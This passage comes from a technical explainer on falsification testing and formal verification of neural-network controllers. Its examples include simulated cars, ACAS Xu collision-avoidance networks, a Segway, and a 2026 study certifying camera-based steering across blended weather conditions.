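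1. Run the system under one set of conditions and calculate the margin.
2. Use the margins measured so far to choose new conditions where the margin may be lower.
3. Repeat until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

The car with two sensors shows why this can save tests. In full daylight (s = 0) and darkness (s = 1), it stops with 18 metres to spare. Suppose the optimiser next tries s = 0.2 and s = 0.8, which give margins of 8 and 10 metres. It moves inwards from s = 0.2, where the margin is smaller, to s = 0.3, where the margin is 3 metres. It then tries s = 0.4, and the car hits the obstacle on the sixth test.

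The same method works badly on the faulty filter. The margin falls smoothly as speed rises, apart from the sudden drop inside the band, so an optimiser would move towards 80 km/h. The results at 61 and 64 km/h would not lead it to 62.5, and random sampling would have a better chance of finding the failure.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, used falsification on a simulated steam condenser controlled by a neural network. The steam flow could vary over time between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. The margin was the smallest distance to either pressure limit during those five seconds. Yaghoubi and Fainekos compared random sampling with simulated annealing, an optimiser that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. They also combined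 each method with a gradient search, which calculates how to change the steam flow to reduce the margin.

| Method | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations per run | Average lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Random sampling with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

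Starting from three constant steam flows, the gradient search by itself reduced the margin to between 0.0002 and 0.0004 but never below zero. It also needed approximations of the model's equations, so it would not work in this form on a system that the tester could run but not inspect.

### Random sampling against search tools

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a yearly competition comparing eight search tools and uniform random sampling on simulated systems, including a car's automatic transmission, a line of cars following each other and a pacemaker. The rules called for ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations in each. In the version with restricted input signals, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of the 29 requirements and in none of the trials for 8.

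One of those eight requires the car with the automatic transmission to stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random sampling and two of the search tools never found a violation. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found one in every trial after an average of 31 simulations. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to suggest inputs, found one on its first simulation in all ten trials. A person might have done the same by trying full throttle and no brake. GLLMPro's prompts named the signals, so the language model could use similar knowledge.

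No tool was best overall, and random sampling sometimes did better than a guided tool. Random sampling found a violation of one limit on speed and engine revolutions in all ten trials, while the search tool ARIsTEO found one in only four.

How much guided search helps also depends on which problems researchers choose. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) left out competition problems on which random sampling succeeded more than half the time within 75 runs, so random sampling looks worse on the remaining problems. It also left out two problems that at most one tool in the 2023 competition could solve. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the tools in the 2024 competition had nearly the same success rates but needed very different numbers of simulations. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*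 (2018) also found large differences in the number of simulations between methods and between problems.

### What a failed search proves

A search that finds no violation proves only that the system passed at the points it tried. The steam condenser is also one of the competition's problems. None of the tools with results for it in 2026 found a violation, although Yaghoubi and Fainekos had found violations eight years earlier. The rule of three does not apply to these searches, because an optimiser chooses each point from earlier results instead of drawing it independently. A tester who wants a statistical limit after a search that finds nothing needs a fresh random sample.

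Some tools try to provide a limit themselves. Part-X fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the test results. The model predicts the margin at untested points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Part-X then uses the model to calculate a 95 percent upper limit on the share of inputs that violate the requirement.

One requirement in the 2026 results was that the transmission stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With restricted inputs, Part-X found violations in all ten trials, yet it gave an upper limit of zero. Random sampling took 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that about 1 input in 74 causes one. For a requirement on the distance between two cars, Part-X found no violations and again gave a limit of zero, but CRLFal found violations in eight of ten trials. Khandait and colleagues say they refrain from analysing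 these limits in depth. The results show that such a limit can be badly wrong when the fitted model does not match the system.

Bayesian optimisation uses a Gaussian process to choose the next test, favouring tests with a low predicted margin or high uncertainty. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) describes using it to test a two-wheeled Segway that had to visit two places without tilting by 0.7 radians or more. In 300 simulations, the lowest margin was 0.225 radians. The researchers also compared 300 simulated runs with matching real ones, and estimated that the tilt differed by at most 0.125 radians at least 95 percent of the time. Since this difference is smaller than the lowest margin, they concluded that the real Segway would stay within the limit with a probability of at least 95 percent, whatever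 its destinations.

This conclusion uses a Lipschitz constant, but only to extend the result from the simulator to the real machine. Under that constant, an error of 0.125 radians in the tilt can change the margin by at most 0.125. The constant does not limit how much the margin changes from one pair of destinations to another. There were 625 possible pairs, so the 300 simulations left at least 325 untried. Akella and colleagues assumed that the search had found the true minimum, citing a proof that the method converges in the long run. They also ran the real Segway seven times under the worst conditions the search found, and it passed each time. By the exact form of the rule of three, seven passes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 35 percent.

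A search proves more when the tester knows a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin across the test conditions. Each result then guarantees a minimum margin at nearby points, and the search can next test the point with the lowest guarantee. For the invented car without the faulty filter, a test at 10 km/h guarantees a positive margin up to about 57 km/h, and a test at 80 km/h guarantees one down to about 77 km/h. The guarantee is lowest at 67 km/h, where a third test gives a margin of 14 metres. This covers the gap and proves that the car complies over the whole range. The proof depends on the constant being valid, but not on the Gaussian process or on finding the exact minimum.

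## How a formal certificate is computed

A search that uses a Lipschitz constant builds its proof from individual tests. A verifier, which is a program that computes certificates, works with whole sets of inputs from the start. It needs a description of the system that it can analyse, such as source code, equations of motion or a network's weights. Most verifiers follow the same scheme:

1. An engineer declares an input set X, such as every speed from 10 to 80 km/h.
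2. The engineer writes the specification φ(x) as formulas.
3. The verifier searches for an x in X that violates φ(x). The search is symbolic, meaning that it uses formulas or ranges that stand for infinitely many inputs at once.
4. The verifier returns a proof that no such x exists, a counterexample, or "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a set that contains a violation, provided its model of the system is correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that lack one property or the other. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample, then calculates bounds on the network's output. Its method is sound but incomplete, because it returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. SobolBox samples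 the network's outputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider.

### A network with three neurons

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Each of its neurons applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it outputs zero ("off") for a negative input and passes on a positive one unchanged ("on"). The network computes

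f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

for x from 0 to 1, and the specification requires f(x) to stay at or below 0.05. Tests at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 all return 0, so the network passes all four.

A verifier might begin with bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the layers to obtain a range that must contain the output. In its simplest form, it treats each neuron separately. As x runs from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 0.6, the second between 0 and 0.5, and the third between 0 and 0.4. The lowest total these ranges allow is 0 − 2 × 0.5 + 0 = −1, and the highest is 0.6 − 0 + 0.4 = 1. The bounds [−1, 1] are correct but too loose to settle whether f(x) can exceed 0.05. The upper bound combines values that never occur together, since the first neuron reaches 0.6 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5, not 0.

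Splitting the range helps. Below 0.4 all three neurons are off, so f(x) = 0. Above 0.6 all three are on, but separate intervals still give only [−0.8, 0.8]. Linear bounds work better because they keep x as a variable:

(x − 0.4) − 2(x − 0.5) + (x − 0.6) = 0.

Both outer parts are therefore safe. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the first neuron is on and the third is off, but the second may be either. Splitting again at 0.5 settles its state:

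| Part of the range | Neurons that are on | f(x) | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | first | x − 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | first and second | 0.6 − x | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 1 | all three | 0 | 0 |

Both middle formulas reach 0.1 at x = 0.5. Running the network there confirms that f(0.5) = 0.1, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample. A fifth test at 0.5 would have found it too. The formulas also give the whole region where the network breaks the limit, which is every x between 0.45 and 0.55.

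If the limit were 0.15, the same steps would produce a certificate, because no part of the range goes above 0.1 and the specification therefore holds at every value of x. The table is the evidence, and anyone can check it with simple arithmetic.

### Logic and integer-programming solvers

When the set of neurons that are on is fixed, a ReLU network becomes a linear formula. The three-neuron network has eight on/off patterns, but only the four in the table can occur (apart from ties at the boundaries). Exact solvers search through these patterns without trying every one.

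One approach translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the second neuron, let z = x − 0.5 be its input, y its output, and d a switch that must be 0 or 1. Four constraints describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.5d, y ≤ z + 0.5(1 − d).

When d = 0, the constraints force y to be 0 and z to be at most 0. When d = 1, they force y to equal z and z to be at least 0. A general-purpose solver can maximise f(x) under the constraints for all three neurons, and will return 0.1.

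Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, noted that off-the-shelf solvers of this kind do not scale to networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. In their method, a logic solver proposes an on/off pattern, and a second solver checks whether any input could produce it. If none could, the second solver returns a short explanation that rules out other patterns too. In the small network, for example, the third neuron cannot be on while the first is off, because x would have to be above 0.6 and below 0.4. This conflict eliminates two of the eight patterns. Kumar also used a logic solver to find the 5-metre strip of violations in the earthquake model.

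*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver of the same name that adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The solver at first lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU function, then corrects them one pair at a time. It splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only when repeated corrections fail.

They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode a well-known hard puzzle. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single neuron can evaluate this clause:

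1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Extra neurons rule out values other than 0 and 1, so a verifier that could always find a counterexample quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This result describes the worst case. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. But a small input set often fixes most neurons in one state, and a single conflict can rule out a huge number of patterns.

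### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on networks of that size made for ACAS Xu. This is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its advisories came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks took less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

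The earlier evidence for using networks came from simulation. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues compared a network with the original table on simulated encounters and found that the network performed slightly better. Such a comparison measures average performance, so it doesn't show whether a network ever gives an absurd advisory.

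Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours altogether. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. For a property that restricted which advisory could follow a weak left turn, Reluplex found a counterexample in the one network they checked.

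The proofs cover continuous ranges of all five inputs, but they apply only to single advisories. A network can therefore satisfy all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns.

### Bound propagation with branching

For larger networks, most leading tools use bound propagation and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. CROWN, the method behind many of them, replaces each neuron that could be either on or off with a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound. It then works backwards from the output to bound the output by a linear function of the network's inputs.

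In the three-neuron example, the second neuron is uncertain between 0.4 and 0.6. For any slope α from 0 to 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, so

f(x) ≤ (x − 0.4) − 2α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 0.2, which is too high to prove a limit of 0.15. With α = 0.5, it equals 0.1 everywhere, which proves the limit without a split at 0.5. An extension, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds, but it cannot always avoid splitting. On the whole range from 0 to 1, for example, linear bounds of this kind lower the upper bound only from 1 to 0.5.

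When the bounds remain too loose, the verifier branches: it creates one case with an uncertain neuron on and another with it off, and bounds each separately. Splitting neurons is usually more practical than splitting inputs for an image network, which may have thousands of inputs. β-CROWN uses the information from each split to tighten the bound. Suppose the second neuron is off, so x − 0.5 is at most 0. Then f(x) = x − 0.4, which could be as high as 0.2 if the verifier considered every x up to 0.6. But subtracting β(x − 0.5), for any β of 0 or more, can only raise the expression in this case. The result is therefore still a valid upper bound:

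f(x) ≤ (x − 0.4) − β(x − 0.5).

With β = 1 the bound is 0.1. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. In exact arithmetic, a verifier is complete for ReLU networks if it keeps branching and solves each fully split case exactly, because the network eventually becomes linear on each branch. But the number of branches can double with every split.

Engineers can also train a network so that its bounds are easier to compute. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, did this for networks that choose operating settings for electricity grids. They added the worst violation allowed by the bounds to the quantity that training minimises. They report verifying all the operational constraints on grids with up to 793 connection points. Their certificates show either that no violation is possible or only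 that any violation stays below a stated size.

### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

The yearly VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common sets of problems. In 2026 it had 13 tools and 3,618 checks on 553 networks. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
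| Image recognition (two vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the checks on VGGNet16 allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons in a known state. The vision transformers are more than 1,000 times smaller because the benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. These transformers classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly, and even at this size, the checks allow each pixel to change by no more than one of its 255 brightness steps.

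A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. The heavy penalty matters because verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. Some benchmarks include networks with known counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, came first. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second.

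On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100, even if it left many checks unanswered, so the ranking does not measure the share of checks that a tool solved. For two image benchmarks, the designers removed cases that basic CROWN could already prove, and for the vision transformers they also removed cases in which an attack found a counterexample. A solve rate on the remaining cases would be a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a manufacturer's own network.

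Progress is easier to see on ACAS Xu, where the competition allows six hours for all 186 checks, or under two minutes each on average. Reluplex's 41 proofs about a distant intruder took more than two and a half hours each on average. Better algorithms account for only part of the difference, because hardware has also improved. Engineers can now run such checks from commercial software, as in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

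### Randomised smoothing

Networks too large for exact analysis can still receive a weaker, probabilistic certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced a classifier with a "smoothed" version. The smoothed version adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common answer.

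Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original network gives the winning answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nobody needs to know anything about the network's internal structure, because adding noise limits how quickly the probability can change from one image to the next. The noise therefore supplies something like the Lipschitz constant that ordinary tests cannot.

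The result is probabilistic because nobody knows p exactly. If the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "pedestrian", p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 percent confidence. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, R is then about 0.62. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "pedestrian", R rises only to about 0.95.

If the estimate of p is correct, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every point within R, whereas a statistical limit on a failure rate allows some inputs to fail. The 0.1 percent risk is that the estimate is wrong and the claimed region is too large. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier and to the neighbourhood of one image. The original network may still fail inside that neighbourhood, and another image needs its own calculation. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes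 smaller than 0.5.

VNN-COMP tools have also begun to include probabilistic methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool NNV has an option based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to predict a range for new outputs. This option scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Reachability and invariants in a closed loop

A vehicle's controller works in a closed loop, so its outputs change what it senses next. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that checking a neural network controller's inputs and outputs alone cannot establish that the vehicle is safe. Verification must also include a model of how the vehicle moves.

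Sun and colleagues used reachability analysis to find where a robot that steers with a neural network and a laser scanner could safely start. They divided the floor into regions in which the scanner's readings are a linear function of the robot's position, plus a constant. For each pair of regions, a solver checked whether the robot could move from one to the other in a single step. They marked every region containing an obstacle as unsafe, then kept marking regions from which the robot might enter an unsafe one until there were none left to mark. A robot that starts in an unmarked region can never hit an obstacle. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of laser beams, so Sun and colleagues first ruled out moves between larger groups of regions.

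Many reachability tools instead follow a set of starting states forward through time. Their bounds usually loosen with each step, and Teuber and colleagues note that the resulting guarantees tend to last seconds rather than minutes or hours. A safety claim about cruise control has to hold for the whole trip, however long it is.

An invariant avoids this limit. It is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds forever. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a simple example of a car that must keep its position p above zero. Its controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. Suppose it may choose only velocities for which

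p + Tv > 0.

If p is above zero when the controller makes a choice, it stays above zero up to and including the next choice. The same argument applies to each later choice, so p always stays above zero. The proof covers every controller that obeys the rule, whether a conventional program or a neural network. The remaining task is to prove that a particular controller obeys it.

### The ACAS X tables

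Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used this approach in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, while the FAA was developing the airliner version of ACAS X. That version reads its advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", from a table of scores that an optimisation program produced. Earlier studies of ACAS X and similar systems relied on simulations and stress tests. Jeannin and colleagues considered ordinary coverage testing hopelessly insufficient, because the important decisions come from the numbers in the table and not from different paths through a program.

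Jeannin and colleagues first worked out a safe region for each advisory without using the table. A safe region is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid the other aircraft, meaning that the two never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The calculation assumes that, after a set delay, the pilot changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more. They then used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that the regions are correct under their model of flight. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a version of the theorem: if an encounter starts in a safe region and every new advisory passes the safe-region test, no collision can occur, however many advisories follow.

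Next they compared the regions with the advisory at each of the table's 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3 percent of the points), where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another available advisory was. The other 97.7 percent include points at which no advisory could guarantee safety.

In one counterexample, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate. If neither changes course, they cross in altitude before they meet and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table gives the advisory "do not climb", the pilot levels off, and the aircraft pass within 67 feet. Jeannin and colleagues traced the advisory mainly to poor estimates of when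 the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

Many of the other counterexamples may be false alarms. The model assumes the pilot follows an advisory forever unless a new one is also provably safe, but the real system could often correct itself later. The model also assumes perfect sensors and two aircraft flying in straight lines.

Another gap in the comparison was that it checked the table only at its grid points, while the safe regions cover a continuous range of conditions. ACAS X interpolates the scores between grid points, and Jeannin and colleagues show how an advisory can have the best score in the middle of a cell without having it at any corner. Even a check of 648 billion points could therefore miss a failure between them. Jeannin and colleagues proposed to close the gap by proving for each cell that no unsafe advisory could have the best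 score, and splitting any cell where the proof failed.

### A driving network with 14,917 counterexample regions

Prebet and colleagues applied invariants to a simulated car on a one-lane highway. A neural network chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and the car must not hit the vehicle ahead. The invariant is that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching, even if the car ahead braked as hard as it could and the car behind braked only at its guaranteed minimum rate.

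For example, suppose both cars brake at 5 m/s², each is 5 metres long, and the network makes a choice every second. The car behind is travelling at 30 m/s and needs 90 metres to stop, while the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 40. The distance between their front bumpers must therefore exceed 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 metres. The car behind may keep its speed for another second only if the distance exceeds 85 metres, and may accelerate at 5 m/s² only if it exceeds 120, so at 70 metres it must brake.

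KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, took less than a minute to check the proof that these rules prevent collisions for a trip of any length. It was harder to check whether the network obeyed the rules in every state that satisfied the invariant. Stopping distances depend on the square of the speed, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which can.

The researchers had trained the network themselves in a widely used highway simulator, where it performed flawlessly. After 3.6 hours, NCubeV returned 14,917 counterexample regions, each a set of inputs for which the network's choice broke the rules. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's usual traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. There were fewer crashes than regions partly because one unsafe choice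 removes the guarantee but does not always cause a crash.

Ordinary testing could also have exposed this network's flaw. When Prebet and colleagues made the car ahead brake hard and limited the network's car to its weakest braking, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 random runs. The usual traffic rarely braked suddenly, so the network had not learned to leave enough room.

The results for the second network are stronger evidence for verification. Prebet and colleagues trained it with frequent emergency stops, and it then completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without crashing. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on its failure rate for starting conditions drawn in the same way. NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations based on them produced 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. The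 two results are compatible because the verifier searched all permitted states, while the random runs started from only a small part of them.

In 221 of those simulated crashes, even full braking would not have prevented the collision, which seemed to contradict the proof. This happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. With finer steps, full braking would have prevented the collision in every case, but the network's own choice still led to a crash in almost all of them.

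Neither network received a certificate, but the proved rules could still protect the first one while it drove. Prebet and colleagues added a monitor that checked each of the network's choices and replaced any that broke the rules. In runs with a braking car ahead, the monitor reduced the network's crashes from 996 in 1,000 runs to none.

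## A steering network certified between tested weather conditions

The highway networks that Prebet and colleagues checked received positions and speeds as numbers. A network that steers from camera images is harder to certify, because someone must first define mathematically which images bad weather can produce. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) did this by blending clear and bad-weather images of the same stretch of road. They calculated how far the steering could drift at any blend and compared the results with simulated drives.

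### Two roads and four networks

A simulated Tesla Model 3 drove two routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h). One route was a highway loop, which the car drove in both directions. The other was a 1.42-mile (2.3 km) lap of an arterial, a main city road, with tighter bends. A network used an image from a front camera to choose the steering angle five times a second. A conventional controller steered through the arterial's two intersections, which the study left out of its measurements.

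Each road had a clear-trained network, which learned only from clear conditions, and a mixed-trained network, which also learned from fog, night and low sun. On the arterial, low sun put the whole road in the shadow of the surrounding terrain.

Bounds take more computation for larger networks, so Ghalan and colleagues first trained a large network for each road and then trained smaller ones to imitate it. The smaller networks have 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons. The largest, the mixed-trained network for the arterial, is nearly as large as its teacher, which has about 107,000. When a network needed more capacity, they widened its layers, because adding layers at the same number of neurons loosened the bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7.

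Each network drove three laps in each condition. A lap failed if the car left its lane at any point.

### One number for the strength of the weather

At each camera position p, the simulator rendered one clear image and one in, say, fog. Each image is a list of brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The study blends the two with a single strength s:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

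A pixel with a brightness of 0.3 in the clear image and 0.7 in the foggy one has a brightness of 0.5 at s = 0.5. The verifier therefore has one unknown, s, instead of one for each of thousands of pixels. Many earlier certificates let every pixel vary independently within a small range. A range wide enough to include a night image would also include images that no camera could take.

The two images must show exactly the same view, so the study needed a simulator. A public collection of real photographs pairs clear and bad weather, but the pictures in each pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and scene also change. Ghalan and colleagues left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that a blend of two images can't represent.

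*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) had already certified steering decisions over a continuous range of weather, using 500 driving images and rain and fog filters with a strength between 0 and 1. Many of the certifications failed when the filters were heavy. That paper counted successes image by image, whereas Ghalan and colleagues combined the images along a route and compared the result with driving.

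They used bound propagation in its basic CROWN form. To tighten the bounds, they divided the range of strengths into 16 equal pieces, bounded the steering on each piece and kept the worst result. With four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the limit, too high for a certificate. A more elaborate version of CROWN took much longer and barely tightened the bounds.

### From lane width to a steering tolerance

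The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide with its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, to spare on each side. To turn this distance into a limit on steering, Ghalan and colleagues used a simple model of a car with speed v and a distance L between its axles. A constant steering error e, in radians, turns the car at a rate of ve/L. After t seconds its heading is wrong by vet/L, so it is moving sideways at v²et/L. Over T seconds the sideways movement adds up to

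y = v²T²e/(2L).

Here v is 8.94 m/s, L is 3.005 metres and T is 1.85 seconds. Setting y to 0.668 metres gives a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees.

T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway laps, using the steering error at which cars began to leave their lane, and reused that value on the arterial.

The steering deviation at each position is the difference between the network's output on the blended image and its output on the clear one. The steering bias is the average of these deviations along the route. The strength of the blend could differ at each position, and a network received a certificate only if no combination of strengths could push the bias past the tolerance in either direction.

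The calculation for the arterial used 133 positions and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each position would give 10¹³³ combinations, which they call impossible to drive or to sample. A tester couldn't drive them all, but could find the worst one by running the network on 133 × 10 = 1,330 stored images and picking the worst strength at each position. This works because an average is highest when each of its terms is highest. Bound propagation also covers the strengths between those ten.

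### Certificates and drives compared

The table gives the greatest distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane, with the weather at full strength.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.91 ft | 1.32 ft, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.39 ft | 0.37 ft, certified | 0.85 ft, certified | 0.54 ft, certified |
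| Arterial, clear-trained | 1.37 ft | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 1.30 ft | 1.95 ft, refused | 1.00 ft, refused | 2.19 ft, certified |

The clear column has no verdicts because the deviation there is zero by definition.

On the highway, all six verdicts agreed with the drives. This agreement is weaker evidence because the value of T came from the same road. But T could vary by a factor of 1.7 without changing any highway verdict, so the agreement did not depend on a precise fit.

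In the arterial results, the mixed-trained network kept within 1.00 foot of the lane centre at night but did not get a certificate. In low sun it got one, although the car used the full 2.19 feet allowed. A certificate in this study is therefore a poor guide to how much room the car had left.

### The worst strengths were in the middle

In four of the six arterial cases, the single strength that produced the largest bias was well below full strength. In two of those four, the bias was within the tolerance at full strength but exceeded it at the intermediate one. The figures are multiples of the tolerance, so anything above 1 is a violation:

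| Clear-trained network, arterial | Bias at full strength | Largest bias at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 |

The network would have passed certification in both conditions with a bound calculated only at full strength, but it failed in both with the bound over all strengths. This is a good argument against checking only the end of a range. The case resembles that of the car with two sensors that failed at dusk.

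The car had already left its lane on every lap at full strength, so an ordinary test programme would have rejected the network in both conditions. This case therefore does not show a certificate finding a failure that driving had missed. Nobody has yet driven the network at strengths of 0.41 or 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues plan to do so, and they describe their evidence for failures between test cases as preliminary.

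The car drove only at full strength, so the network never received an image at 0.41 or 0.60. This weakens their further argument that the intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane. At full strength, the calculated bias was within the tolerance, and the car still failed. Similarly, the clear-trained network in low sun on the highway had a bias within the tolerance at every fixed strength, and it was refused certification because the strength was allowed to vary along the road. So in at least three of the five cases where a car left its lane, the bias at the strength used in the drive did not predict the failure.

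Averaging over a whole lap may be part of the reason. The positions are 1.6 seconds apart. If the steering deviation is five times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and everywhere between them, and zero elsewhere, the car drifts about 2.5 metres and leaves its lane unless the network corrects itself. Yet the average over all 133 positions is only 10/133, or about 0.08, of the tolerance. Deviations to the left on one bend can also cancel deviations to the right on another. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried judging each network by its worst image, but that rejected networks that drove well. An average over about two seconds would be closer to the calculation behind the tolerance than either the lap average or the worst image.

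The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the centre of its lane. In clear conditions this network already strayed by up to 1.37 feet, which left 0.82 feet, or 37 percent of the budget. Once a car has drifted, its camera records images from positions the calculation did not include. Even on the normal path, the verifier examined only one control step in eight, so the certificate covers a continuous range of strengths but only a sample of positions.

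*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses reachability analysis instead of averaging. A group of starting states passes only if every path from it meets the specification, so a brief but serious error cannot be averaged out.

### Two safe drives without a certificate

The mixed-trained network drove the arterial safely in fog and at night, yet its bias could reach 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times in the opposite direction at night. Ghalan and colleagues found actual strengths of each condition, set position by position, that produce these values. Those strengths are counterexamples to the specification, so the values are not just loose bounds, and no sound verifier could have certified the network.

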